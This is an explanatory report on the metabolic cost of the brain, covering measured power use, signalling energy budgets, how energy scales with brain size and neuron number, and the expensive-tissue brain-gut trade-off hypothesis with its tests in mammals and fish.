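# Metabolic limits on the size of biological brains, and whether machines escape them

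## How much energy does the human brain use?

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses roughly 20 watts day and night, a little more than a bright LED bulb. Although that is very little power for a machine, it is a lot for an animal, which has to get it from food. An animal that evolves a larger brain must eat more or use less energy elsewhere in its body, and biologists have long argued about how humans managed it. Writers on artificial intelligence suggest that this limit may not apply to machines, because computers draw their power from an electricity grid.

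### Some terms

Energy can be measured in kilocalories or joules. A banana holds about 100 kilocalories, and one kilocalorie (the "calorie" on food labels) equals 4,184 joules. Power is energy per unit of time. One watt is one joule per second, so a 2,000-watt kettle uses 2,000 joules every second. The basal metabolic rate is the power a warm-blooded animal uses when it is awake, completely at rest, fasting and neither hot nor cold. In a young adult human, it is about 85 watts, or 1,750 kilocalories a day.

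Relative brain size means brain size compared with what one would expect for an animal of that body mass, and biologists call an increase in it encephalization. By one common formula, a human brain is about seven times as large as a typical mammal of human weight would have. A scaling exponent describes how fast a cost grows with size. It is the number b in

cost = a × size^b

where a is a constant. If b is 1, doubling the size doubles the cost. Below 1, cost grows more slowly than size. A widely used exponent for the energy use of whole animals is 0.75, and since 2^0.75 is about 1.7, an animal twice as heavy needs only about 1.7 times the power.

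### How physiologists measure it

The brain stores almost no fuel, so it depends on what the blood delivers through a network of capillaries. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025) puts the length of this network at about 400 miles. Nearly all of the fuel is glucose, which cells break down with oxygen to make adenosine triphosphate (ATP), the molecule that powers most of the work inside a cell. Physiologists can therefore work out the brain's energy use from the rate of blood flow and the difference in glucose and oxygen between the blood entering the brain and the blood leaving it.

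In *The Nitrous Oxide Method for the Quantitative Determination of Cerebral Blood Flow*, Kety and Schmidt (1948) found a way to measure blood flow through the brain. The subject breathes a little nitrous oxide for about ten minutes while the experimenter samples blood from an artery and from the internal jugular vein, which drains the brain. The gas dissolves into the brain tissue, and the faster the blood flows, the sooner the level in the vein reaches that in the artery. Multiplying the flow by the drop in oxygen concentration between artery and vein gives the rate at which the brain uses oxygen. In one group of rested young men, 100 grams of brain received 55 millilitres of blood a minute and used 3.3 millilitres of oxygen, so each 100 millilitres of blood lost 6 millilitres of oxygen.

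The usual textbook value is slightly higher. BioNumbers' *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain*, an entry in a database of biological measurements, lists 3.5 millilitres per 100 grams per minute. At that rate, a 1,400-gram brain uses 49 millilitres a minute, almost 20% of the oxygen a young adult uses at rest. The brain is about 2% of body mass, so it uses roughly ten times its share by weight.

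This method averages over the whole brain. To measure separate regions, physiologists use a radioactively labelled relative of glucose called deoxyglucose. Cells take it up as they do glucose, but its breakdown stops after an early step, so the molecule stays trapped where the cell was using fuel. Ordinary labelled glucose is unsuitable because its products leave the tissue too quickly, as Sokoloff explained in 1977. In people, positron emission tomography (PET) detects the trapped label from outside the head. Functional MRI is a poorer guide to energy use. It tracks the oxygen level of the blood, and when a region becomes active, its blood flow rises by more than its oxygen use (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, *The metabolic costs of cognition*, 2025). The scan shows where activity has changed but doesn't give a figure in watts.

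### From kilocalories to watts

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has published one of the most detailed estimates of the total. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, multiplied the 86 billion neurons of a human brain by an average glucose cost per neuron and got 129 grams of glucose a day, or 516 kilocalories. The conversion runs:

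516 kcal × 4,184 J/kcal = about 2,159,000 J per day

2,159,000 J ÷ 86,400 s = about 25 W

Other published figures go as low as 10 watts, even though physiologists have measured the brain's energy use for more than seventy years. Part of the spread comes from differences in method. The figure of 516 kilocalories assumes an average energy use per neuron across six species and rounds the energy in a gram of glucose to 4 kilocalories. Using the glucose use measured in humans, also in Herculano-Houzel, and the more accurate 3.7 kilocalories per gram gives closer to 22 watts. Estimates based on oxygen are lower still. Burning glucose releases about 21 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so the 49 millilitres a minute in BioNumbers come to 17 watts. The glucose and oxygen estimates differ because fully burning one molecule of glucose takes six molecules of oxygen, while the human figures in Herculano-Houzel's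 tables work out at about five. Either some of the glucose is not fully burned or the separate measurements are slightly inconsistent.

Brain mass matters too. Herculano-Houzel's human brain weighs 1,509 grams, about 8% more than the 1,400 grams behind the 49 millilitres.

The lowest estimates probably count something narrower than the brain's total fuel use. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, cites a 1989 calculation by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that starts from 10 watts of "usable" energy. Cells capture only about half of the energy in glucose as ATP and immediately lose the rest as heat, so a figure for usable energy will be well below one for fuel. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) uses 12 watts. An engineering review, *The blood-brain barrier* (2013), gives 15 to 20. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies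 for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) uses "about 20 W", although Coggan also co-wrote the 12-watt paper.

The rest of this report uses 20 watts for the brain's power, a round number between the oxygen and glucose results. This is slightly high, since a fifth of an 85-watt basal rate is 17 watts, but the difference is too small to affect the arguments about machines, which involve factors of thousands or millions.

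### What the energy pays for

Most of the brain's energy goes on pumping ions. A neuron keeps its inside about 60 millivolts below its outside, a difference called the resting potential, by pushing sodium out and potassium in. When the neuron fires, channels in its membrane open and sodium rushes in. This brief pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels down the cell's output fibre, the axon, to junctions with other neurons called synapses. There it releases a chemical transmitter, usually glutamate, which opens channels in the receiving cell and lets in more sodium. The ions flow down their electrochemical gradients, which uses no energy at the time, but pumps then have to put them back, using one molecule of ATP for every three sodium ions they expel. Sodium also leaks in while a neuron is silent, so maintaining the resting potential uses energy too. The cell also uses energy to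 rebuild its own parts.

Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, calculated how signalling energy is divided in rodent grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and most of the synapses. They counted the ions that cross the membrane and converted the count into ATP use. Spikes used the most energy, but that result relied on an old measurement from the squid giant axon, which lets in four times as much sodium per spike as it needs. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, repeated the calculation with a factor of 1.24, measured in mammalian neurons. Spikes fell from 47% of signalling energy to 21%, and the receptors on receiving cells rose from 34% to 50%.

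In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) started with the measured glucose use of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and subtracted the energy used for upkeep and resting potentials to estimate how much remained for spikes.

| | Attwell and Laughlin, rodent | Howarth and colleagues, rodent | Lennie, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages are of | signalling energy | all energy | all energy |
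| Spikes | 47% | 16% | about 5% |
| Synapses | 37% | 44% | about 8% |
| Resting potentials | 13% | 15% | 38% |
| Upkeep | left out | 25% | about half |

Lennie's column differs greatly from the other two, and most later work conflicts with it. In *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function* (2018), Yu, Herman and colleagues checked a calculated budget against PET and other measurements. They estimated that signalling uses about 70% of the awake cortex's energy in both humans and rats. In the review *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (2014), Karbowski also concludes that synapses use the most energy, and suggests that the early budgets were based on too low a probability that a spike releases transmitter.

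Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as signalling. Howarth and colleagues include resting potentials and report 75% for signalling overall, while Jamadar and colleagues exclude them and report 70% for grey matter. Without resting potentials, the figure from Howarth and colleagues would drop to 60%.

Upkeep is the least certain part of the brain's energy budget, with estimates ranging from a quarter of the total to a half. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) blocked one process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured how far oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the cell's internal scaffolding and making fats used a lot of energy, while making proteins used surprisingly little. However, slices from a growing brain may not be a good guide to an intact adult one. Signalling takes a smaller share in white matter,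 where about four fifths of the energy goes on resting potentials and upkeep.

### Why few neurons can fire at once

By Lennie's estimate, a single spike in a human cortical neuron uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules, including the synaptic activity it sets off. Dividing the energy left over for spikes by that amount, and by 19 billion cortical neurons, gives an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about one every six seconds. Yet neurons in monkeys performing a task can fire up to 100 times a second for short periods. If a strong signal means 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, there is only enough energy for one neuron in 312 to send one at any moment, with all the others silent. An average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 per second would take more than the whole body does.

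These numbers are probably too strict. Lennie's estimate of the energy per spike assumes an axon as inefficient as the squid's, although correcting this raises the average firing rate that the energy supply can sustain only to about 0.2 spikes per second. The result depends more on what share of the energy is reserved for upkeep and resting potentials. Yu and colleagues infer a rate of about 1.2 spikes per second in the awake human cortex, about seven times Lennie's figure. Even at that rate, only about one neuron in forty could fire at 50 spikes per second at once. For rodents, Attwell and Laughlin estimate that at most 15% of neurons can be active together. The estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, but in all of them most of the cortex has to be quiet most of the time.

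### Thinking hard, resting and going hungry

Sokoloff, Mangold and colleagues (1955), in *The Effect of Mental Arithmetic on Cerebral Circulation and Metabolism*, tested whether hard thinking makes the brain use more energy. They measured the brain's oxygen use in 13 young men from a university, once while each man lay still and again while he did sums in his head. Average oxygen use was identical in the two conditions, although pulse and blood pressure rose and the brain's electrical rhythms changed during the arithmetic.

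The experimenters suggested, among other explanations, that busier regions might be balanced by quieter ones. Later imaging largely supports this. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a flickering pattern, while a network of regions that is active at rest becomes less active during many tasks. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that goal-directed thought raises the whole brain's energy use by about 5%, or one watt on top of twenty. Raichle's *The restless brain* (2015) gives a similar figure for changes in activity. A resting brain still runs its pumps, repairs its cells and passes signals around.

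Sources disagree on whether the brain uses less energy during sleep. Sokoloff and colleagues cite a finding of no change in natural sleep, while Lennie, drawing on later literature, says that sleep lowers consumption.

The brain cannot cut its energy use much during hunger either. Without ATP the pumps stop, the ion gradients run down and neurons begin to die. After the heart stops, brain damage sets in within about five minutes. Most other tissues can switch fuels easily, but the brain normally depends on glucose (*Substrates of Cerebral Metabolism*, in *Basic Neurochemistry*, 1999). During a fast the liver keeps releasing glucose into the blood, and over several days it makes more and more ketone bodies, a fuel derived from fat that the brain can burn instead. A large brain is therefore risky for a wild animal, because its energy demand continues when food is scarce.

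### The share in other animals

Most animals spend far less of their energy on the brain. Mink, Blumenschine and Adams (1981), in *Ratio of central nervous system to body metabolism in vertebrates*, compared 42 species and found that most spend between 2% and 8% of their resting energy on the brain and spinal cord together. The mean was 5.3% and hardly differed between cold-blooded and warm-blooded animals. The exceptions include the mouse at 8.5%, horses, cows, pigs and chickens at 2% or less, the ostrich at 0.7% and the finback whale at 0.5%. Many of the 42 values are calculated from brain weight rather than measured, so the low values for very large animals need some caution. Herculano-Houzel gives a similar range, 2 to 10%, for the brains of non-human vertebrates.

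Primates use an unusually large share of their energy on the central nervous system, more than 10% in every species that Mink and colleagues included. Humans use even more, about 20% in adulthood and a higher share in childhood. If a person used the average vertebrate's share, the whole central nervous system would run on about 4.5 watts. The human brain uses about 15 watts more than that, and human ancestors had to get the extra energy by eating more or by using less in the rest of the body.

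## How does a brain's energy cost grow with its size?

The extra food human ancestors needed at each stage depended on how quickly energy use rises as a brain grows. The neuroscientist Jan Karbowski found that, across mammals, a brain's energy use rises more slowly than its volume but faster than a body's energy use rises with body mass. Herculano-Houzel compared energy use with the number of neurons instead, and found that a neuron uses about as much energy in a mouse as in a human.

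### Energy use and brain volume

Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, collected published measurements of oxygen and glucose use in the brains of awake, resting adult mammals. The eleven species range from mice to humans and include cats, dogs, sheep and goats. Taking logarithms of the scaling formula gives

log(cost) = log(a) + b × log(size)

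so if the formula holds, a plot of log cost against log size is a straight line with slope b. The slope was 0.86, give or take 0.03, for both oxygen and glucose.

For whole bodies, the usual exponent is 0.75, though some physiologists argue for about 0.67. The gap between the brain's 0.86 and the body's 0.75 matters more as the size difference grows. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* rounds the brain's exponent to 0.85 and estimates that a brain 100 times larger uses about 50 times the energy, while a body 100 times larger uses about 31 times.

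The brain typically uses a smaller share of the body's energy in larger animals. Brain size rises with body mass to the power of about 0.75, and the brain's energy use rises with brain size to the power of 0.86, so the brain's energy use rises with body mass to the power of 0.86 × 0.75, or about 0.65. An animal 100 times heavier than another would typically have a brain about 32 times larger, which uses about 20 times the energy, while its whole body uses about 32 times the energy. The brain's share falls by more than a third, which is consistent with the low shares in horses and cows. The steep exponent of 0.86 becomes a problem when the brain grows and the body does not keep pace, as happened in human evolution.

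Karbowski also asked why the exponent is below 1. A cubic millimetre of grey matter holds roughly the same number of synapses in a small brain as in a large one. If every synapse used the same amount of energy, total energy use would rise in proportion to volume. The average synapse in a larger brain must therefore use less, probably because neurons fire less often or because more of their spikes fail to release any transmitter.

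Karbowski expected the energy used per neuron, by contrast, to rise with brain size. Older counts suggested that the density of neurons in the cortex falls as brain volume rises, with an exponent between −0.20 and −0.32. Since the cortex's total energy use rises with volume to the power of 0.85, energy per neuron would rise with an exponent between 0.05 and 0.17. In a cortex 1,000 times larger, each neuron would use 1.4 to 3.2 times as much energy. That seemed reasonable, since neurons in larger brains tend to have longer fibres, with more membrane to keep charged.

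### Energy use and the number of neurons

Herculano-Houzel tested this expectation using direct counts of neurons. To count neurons, experimenters break down preserved brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, evenly suspended in the liquid. They count the nuclei in a small sample under a microscope, use an antibody to find what fraction belong to neurons, and scale up to the whole brain. Herculano-Houzel then multiplied published glucose use per gram by brain mass and divided by the number of neurons to get the energy budget per neuron. This budget includes the energy used by supporting cells called glia, which take up much of the brain's glucose and pass some of it to neurons as lactate.

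| | Brain mass (g) | Neurons | Glucose use per gram (µmol/min) | Glucose use per billion neurons (µmol/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.42 | 71 million | 0.89 | 5.2 |
| Rat | 1.8 | 200 million | 0.68 | 6.1 |
| Squirrel | 5.5 | 472 million | 0.60 | 7.1 |
| Macaque | 87 | 6.4 billion | 0.36 | 4.9 |
| Baboon | 149 | 10.9 billion | 0.44 | 6.0 |
| Human | 1,509 | 86 billion | 0.31 | 5.4 |

The number of neurons varies 1,213-fold across these species, but the cost per neuron varies only 1.4-fold and does not rise steadily with brain size. The mouse and human values differ by about 5%. The average is 5.79 micromoles of glucose a minute for every billion neurons, which converts to kilocalories as follows:

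5.79 µmol/min × 1,440 min = about 8,340 µmol per day

8,340 µmol × 180 g/mol = about 1.5 g per day

1.5 g × 4 kcal/g = 6 kcal per day

A brain uses about 0.3 watts per billion neurons. By this rule, human neurons use a typical amount of energy. The human brain takes a fifth of the body's energy because it has so many neurons, about ten times as many as a rodent brain of the same size would have.

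Energy use per neuron varies greatly between parts of the brain. About 80% of the neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. A neuron in the cortex uses about 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel and Rothman (2022), in *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism*, estimate that the cortex uses about half of the brain's energy with only 15 to 25% of its neurons. An extra billion cortical neurons would use about 16 kilocalories a day, and an extra billion in the cerebellum less than 1. The average of 6 kilocalories therefore applies only to brains with the usual proportions of cortical and cerebellar neurons, which Herculano-Houzel found to be fairly constant across mammals.

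### How both rules fit the same data

The two accounts use the same energy measurements, which Herculano-Houzel took from Karbowski's collection. In the six species with neuron counts, energy use rises with brain mass to the power 0.87, very close to Karbowski's 0.86. Neuron density in these species scales with brain mass to the power −0.12, so the number of neurons rises with mass to the power 0.88. If every neuron used the same amount of energy, total energy use would also rise to the power 0.88, which is very close to the measured 0.87.

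The exponent should then depend on which animals are in the sample. Larger rodent brains have larger, more widely spaced neurons, and neuron density scales with brain mass to the power −0.37. In primates, density falls much less, scaling to the power −0.12. If every neuron uses the same amount of energy, a rodent brain ten times heavier would use about 4.3 times the energy, and a primate brain ten times heavier about 7.5 times. Elsewhere in the same paper, Herculano-Houzel treats primate neuron density as constant, which would raise the primate figure to ten times.

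The disagreement was over whether each neuron uses more energy in a larger brain. Karbowski's estimate assumed that neuron density falls with brain size in the same way in all mammals, but the later counts showed that it does not. By 2014 Karbowski had accepted the new result, and *Constancy and trade-offs* describes energy use per neuron as roughly the same across species. It adds that neurons in large brains are less active on average, which may explain how larger neurons use about as much energy as smaller ones.

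### How good is the evidence?

The six species are a small sample, all rodents or primates, and humans are the only great apes among them. Herculano-Houzel estimated that the orangutan brain uses 180 kilocalories a day by assuming that it has a third as many neurons as the human brain and that each neuron uses the average amount of energy. More than a decade later, Herculano-Houzel and Rothman still counted only six species with suitable measurements of the whole brain.

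Karbowski's larger sample has weaknesses too. Where no whole-brain value was available, Karbowski averaged the values reported for individual regions without weighting them by size. Closely related species are also not fully independent evidence, since they may share a trait through common ancestry. Karbowski did not correct for this, arguing that the fit was too close for it to matter.

The measurements come from many laboratories, and some conflict. A baboon neuron uses about a fifth more energy than a macaque neuron when measured by glucose consumption, but little more than half as much when measured by oxygen consumption. Herculano-Houzel's tables imply that the macaque brain uses about 7.4 molecules of oxygen per molecule of glucose and the baboon brain 3.4, when the expected number is six. Differences between the animals may explain some of this, but at least one of the measurements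 is probably substantially wrong. Energy use per neuron varies 1.8-fold across the four species with oxygen data.

Herculano-Houzel found no significant correlation between energy use per neuron and brain size. But with only six species, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so a weak trend could easily go undetected. Energy use per neuron also varies less between species for the whole brain, where the standard deviation is 13% of the mean, than for the cortex (33%) or the cerebellum (41%). The data make it unlikely that a human neuron uses several times as much energy as a mouse neuron, which was possible under Karbowski's original estimate, but they can't rule out a difference of a third or a half.

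### Birds have cheaper neurons

Pigeons are the clearest exception to the fixed budget. Von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022) used PET to measure glucose use in the brains of awake and anaesthetised pigeons, in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*. In awake birds, a billion neurons used 1.86 micromoles of glucose a minute, about a third of the mammalian average. By these figures, a gram of pigeon brain holds about a third more neurons than a gram of rat brain but uses 40% as much glucose. At the pigeon's rate, 86 billion neurons would use about 8 watts.

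Onur Güntürkün's research group expected bird neurons to use less energy because they are small, but was surprised by how much less they used. Size alone could not explain the difference, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022). Güntürkün suggests that birds' higher body temperature may play a part, along with other factors not yet identified. This is only one species of bird, but it suggests that 6 kilocalories per billion neurons is at most a regularity among mammals, not a minimum for all nervous systems.

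### Do neurons or blood vessels set the cost?

Energy use per neuron also varies widely within a single brain. Ventura-Antunes, Dasgupta and Herculano-Houzel (2022), in *Resting Rates of Blood Flow and Glucose Use per Neuron*, counted cells and measured capillaries in 53 structures in the brains of three rats, then compared 22 of the structures with published rates of glucose use. Average neuron density varied more than 400-fold between structures outside the white matter, while capillary density varied only about fourfold across the whole brain. Glucose use was higher where there were more capillaries but did not correlate significantly with neuron density, so each neuron used less glucose where neurons were more densely packed. A companion study of mice, *Energy supply per neuron is constrained by capillary density*, found a similar mismatch between neurons and capillaries.

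Herculano-Houzel and Rothman argue from such results that the blood supply limits how much energy the brain uses. The brain takes up only about 40% of the oxygen in its blood, but it cannot easily take up more because oxygen has to diffuse out of the capillaries. Unlike muscle, the brain has almost no idle capillaries to open when activity rises. In their model, even doubling the blood flow to a region raises its oxygen use by only about 40%. Neurons would then share the oxygen that the local capillaries can deliver.

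Energy use follows neuron density closely between species, but density has little effect within a brain. This may be because larger brains have fewer capillaries per unit of volume as well as fewer neurons. Karbowski (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism and Blood Flow*, found that capillary length per cortical neuron (about 10 micrometres) and blood flow per cortical neuron are nearly constant across mammals. A limit on blood supply could therefore explain why energy use per neuron appears fixed. But neurons could also influence how many capillaries grow. Animals raised in the dark, for example, develop fewer blood vessels in the visual cortex.

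Some evidence suggests that the brain's energy use rose faster in human evolution than either rule predicts. *Fossil skulls reveal that blood flow rate to the brain increased faster* estimates blood flow in human ancestors from the size of the holes in the skull through which the carotid arteries pass. The estimated flow rose faster than brain volume. If energy use rose in proportion to blood flow, the exponent in the human lineage was above 1, whereas a fixed budget gives a primate brain an exponent of 1 at most. This evidence is indirect because the estimate depends on the assumption that blood reached the brain in the same pattern in these ancestors as in living humans, which nobody can test at present.

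### A human brain ten times larger

The practical difference between the rules is easiest to see for a brain ten times larger than a human one. It would weigh about 15 kilograms, compared with roughly 10 for a sperm whale's, the largest of any living mammal. With ten times as many neurons and a fixed budget for each, the energy use would be

860 billion neurons × 6 kcal per billion = about 5,200 kcal per day, or 250 W

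An adult usually eats 2,000 to 2,500 kilocalories a day, so this brain alone would need more than twice as much food as a whole person. With an exponent of 0.86, the increase is smaller:

10^0.86 = about 7.2

The result depends on the starting figure. Starting from 20 watts gives about 145 watts, and starting from Herculano-Houzel's 25 watts gives about 180.

Most of the gap between 180 and 250 watts arises because "ten times larger" can mean ten times the neurons or ten times the mass. The 250-watt figure is for a brain with ten times the neurons. A brain with ten times the mass would have about 650 billion neurons, if neuron density kept falling as it does across primates. At the same energy use per neuron, it would use about 190 watts, close to the 180 from Karbowski's exponent.

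| Assumption | Power | Energy per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the neurons, fixed budget per neuron | 250 W | 5,200 kcal |
| Ten times the mass, fixed budget, primate density trend | 190 W | 3,900 kcal |
| Ten times the volume, exponent 0.86, starting from 25 W | 180 W | 3,700 kcal |
| Ten times the volume, exponent 0.86, starting from 20 W | 145 W | 3,000 kcal |

Even the lowest estimate is more energy than an adult usually gets from food. The rest of the body would still need 60 to 65 watts at rest, so the brain would account for roughly 70 to 80% of resting energy use, compared with about 20% today. These figures exclude the energy used by any extra muscle and bone needed to carry a 15-kilogram brain.

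All four figures extrapolate beyond the evidence, because the human brain is the largest in both sets of measurements. They also cover only the supply of energy. An animal with such a brain would need far more feeding time or much richer food, and would have to get rid of the extra heat.

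## Did humans pay for a larger brain with a smaller gut?

In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that human ancestors could support a larger brain without using more energy overall because their guts shrank at the same time. The figures for the human body fit the hypothesis very well, but tests on other animals have given mixed results, and newer measurements suggest that humans do use more energy than other apes.

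### The argument

In *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis*, Aiello and Wheeler (1995) started from a mismatch between the energy use of the human brain and that of the whole body. A human brain is about a kilogram heavier than expected for an average 65-kilogram mammal. By their figures, it uses 14.6 watts, compared with 3 for the average mammal's brain. Other things being equal, a person's basal metabolic rate should then be 11 or 12 watts above the average for a mammal of that size, but it is about average.

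The usual explanation had been that better food gave human ancestors the extra energy for a larger brain. In *Brains and guts in human evolution* (1997), Aiello objected that richer food provides extra energy only if people eat as much as other primates do, and hunter-gatherers eat considerably less. Better food also can't explain why the human basal metabolic rate is ordinary. If the total is the same and the brain uses more of it, some other part of the body has to use less.

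Shrinking most tissues would save too little energy to offset a larger brain. A kilogram of resting muscle uses about half a watt, so to save enough, human ancestors would have had to replace 19 kilograms of muscle, or 70% of the total, with tissue that used no energy. The brain, heart, kidneys, liver and gut, by contrast, make up less than 7% of body mass but account for almost 70% of the basal metabolic rate.

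Aiello and Wheeler compared the mass of each of these organs in a 65-kilogram man with the mass one would expect in a primate of the same weight. For the brain and gut, they fitted lines to data from monkeys and apes. The line for the gut is

log(gut mass in kg) = 0.853 × log(body mass in kg) − 1.271

which gives 1.88 kilograms for a 65-kilogram animal. A human gut weighs about 1.1 kilograms, or 40% less. The table combines the masses and power differences in Mann (2002), in *Evolutionary implications for human brain development and fatty acid intake*, with Aiello's figures for power per kilogram.

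| | Actual mass (kg) | Expected mass (kg) | Power per kg (W) | Difference in power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.30 | 0.45 | 11.2 | +9.5 |
| Heart | 0.30 | 0.32 | 32.3 | −0.6 |
| Kidneys | 0.30 | 0.24 | 23.3 | +1.4 |
| Liver | 1.40 | 1.56 | 12.2 | −2.0 |
| Gut | 1.10 | 1.88 | 12.2 | −9.5 |
| All five | 4.40 | 4.45 | | −1.2 |

Only the brain and gut are far from their expected mass, and the two differences cancel:

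Larger brain: 0.85 kg × 11.2 W/kg = 9.5 W more

Smaller gut: 0.78 kg × 12.2 W/kg = 9.5 W less

The brain's extra power use is 9.5 watts here, rather than 11 or 12, because primates already have larger brains than the average mammal.

Aiello argues that the other organs had little room to shrink. The heart must pump blood around the whole body, the kidneys must concentrate urine, and the liver must store and release the glucose the brain needs. Gut size depends on diet as well as body size, so it can vary more.

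The match between the two values of 9.5 watts is probably less exact than it looks. A brain power of 14.6 watts is at the low end of the published estimates. If a 1.4-kilogram brain uses 20 watts, the extra 850 grams would use about 12 watts, and the smaller gut would cover only about four fifths of that. The liver and gut also have identical values for power per kilogram, which suggests that the original measurement covered the two together. If a kilogram of gut uses less than a kilogram of liver, the saving is smaller. The expected gut mass also depends on which primates are in the sample. This sample included colobines, many of which are leaf-eating monkeys with large guts, and the expected mass might be lower without them. The human gut would probably still be smaller than expected.

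### Better food as a precondition

An animal can manage with a smaller gut only if its food is easy to digest. Leaves need large chambers where microbes can ferment them, while sugary fruit, oily seeds and meat need only a simple stomach and a fairly long small intestine. Lar gibbons, for example, spend more time eating fruit than leaves, while siamangs, another kind of gibbon, do the opposite. Lar gibbons have smaller guts and larger brains for their body size than siamangs do.

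Aiello and Wheeler found the same pattern across 18 species of monkeys and apes. Relative gut size and relative brain size had a correlation of −0.69, so differences in one would statistically account for about half of the variation in the other. Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik later reanalysed the data, correcting for shared ancestry, and the link held up, according to *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues, 2014).

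Aiello calls better food a "prime releaser" of brain growth rather than a "prime mover". Better food removed an obstacle by allowing the gut to shrink, but a larger brain would still have evolved only if it helped its owners survive or reproduce. Aiello suggests several ways it could have helped. Human ancestors who lived on the ground probably formed larger groups, where it was useful to understand and sometimes deceive others, and they had larger territories to remember. Walking upright also freed their hands for skilled movements.

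Diet may also have helped drive the growth of the brain. Finding rich but scattered food is mentally demanding, and Aiello cites a comparison of primates in which diet and group size were each independently linked to the size of the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex. Mann goes further and attributes the selective pressure for larger brains to better food. Brain membranes are rich in certain long-chain fatty acids, and Mann proposes that early humans got them by scavenging the brains of grazing animals, which carnivores tend to leave behind along with the bone marrow. But a supply of these fatty acids also looks more like a precondition than a cause, because it doesn't explain why individuals with larger brains left more descendants.

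Guts don't fossilise, so we have to infer from bones when their size changed. Soon after 2 million years ago, the early human species *Homo ergaster* had a brain of just over 800 cubic centimetres, about 70% larger than the average for the australopithecines, earlier and more ape-like members of the human family. Some of the increase reflects a larger body. A *Homo ergaster* skeleton from Nariokotome in Kenya also has a barrel-shaped chest and a narrower pelvis than the australopithecines, which would have left less room for a gut. This fits the hypothesis, but Aiello also explains the species' tall, slender build as an adaptation to heat, so a narrow waist may be weak evidence about diet.

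### A test on 100 mammals

If brains and guts compete for energy in mammals generally, species with large brains for their body size should tend to have small guts. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested this in 100 species, 23 of them primates.

The researchers compared each organ's mass with the body's fat-free mass, because a fat animal's organs all look small relative to its total weight. If some species in a sample are fatter than others, using total weight will make brain and gut size seem to rise and fall together, which could hide a real trade-off.

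Even with this correction, Navarrete and colleagues found no trade-off between brain and gut. They did find that mammals with larger brains tend to store less fat. Fat tissue uses little energy, so having less of it saves an animal little, at least at rest. They interpreted fat and brains as alternative ways to survive a food shortage, since an animal can live off its reserves or be clever enough to keep finding food.

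Researchers disagreed about what this meant for humans. According to National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains*, Aiello and Wheeler replied that they had proposed an explanation for humans, not a general rule for mammals, while Robert Martin, another specialist in brain evolution, disagreed with them. In Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*, Aiello praised the data, but other scientists objected that the sample included no humans.

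I find this reply only partly convincing.

Aiello and Wheeler used 18 non-human primates as evidence, so they expected the trade-off to hold at least among primates. If it holds only in humans, the evidence comes from one species, and in one species any small organ can seem to have freed the energy for a large one. However, humans don't follow the pattern that Navarrete and colleagues did find, and an average over 100 mammals can be a poor guide to a single species. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (2016), by Herman Pontzer and colleagues, reports that humans have both the largest brains and the highest percentage of body fat among the great apes.

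### Why a trade-off can disappear across species

A larger brain forces another organ to shrink only if the total energy supply is fixed. In Aiello and Wheeler's figures, the human brain and gut together use 28 watts, the same as expected for a primate of that weight. The last row is a hypothetical animal with a larger energy supply.

| | Brain (W) | Gut (W) | Together (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected 65-kg primate | 5 | 23 | 28 |
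| Human | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| Invented primate with more energy | 8 | 27 | 35 |

The invented primate has both a larger brain and a larger gut than the expected one. If a sample contains many such animals, the correlation between brain and gut size can be zero or even positive, even though no animal can use the same watt for both organs. The correlation depends on whether species differ more in how much energy they have or in how they divide it.

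Isler and van Schaik found in 2006 that mammals with larger brains tend to have higher basal metabolic rates, which conflicts with the older finding of no link that Aiello relied on. Different lineages may also save energy in different ways. Some comparisons have found smaller testes in large-brained bats, for example, and such savings would make any link between brain and gut size harder to detect across 100 species.

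This explanation makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because almost any negative result could be explained by differences in energy supply. Better tests either hold the supply roughly constant or change brain size directly and see what happens to the gut, and researchers have tried both in fish.

### Cichlids and guppies

Lake Tanganyika in East Africa has many closely related species of cichlid fish with very different diets, and those that eat algae have much longer guts than those that eat animals. Tsuboi and colleagues measured the brains and guts of 490 fish from 54 species and corrected for body mass, sex, diet and shared ancestry. They also corrected for the depth at which each species lives, as a rough stand-in for energy supply, because fish in deeper water generally have lower metabolic rates.

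Cichlid species with longer guts had smaller brains, and a result this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance (P = 0.009). But the effect was tiny: brain mass scaled with gut length to the power −0.013, so a species with a gut twice as long would have a brain only about 1% smaller. Gut length is also an imperfect measure of how much energy a gut uses. The cichlid data support the direction of the trade-off, but not an effect as large as the one proposed for humans, whose guts are 40% lighter than expected and whose brains are almost three times as heavy as expected.

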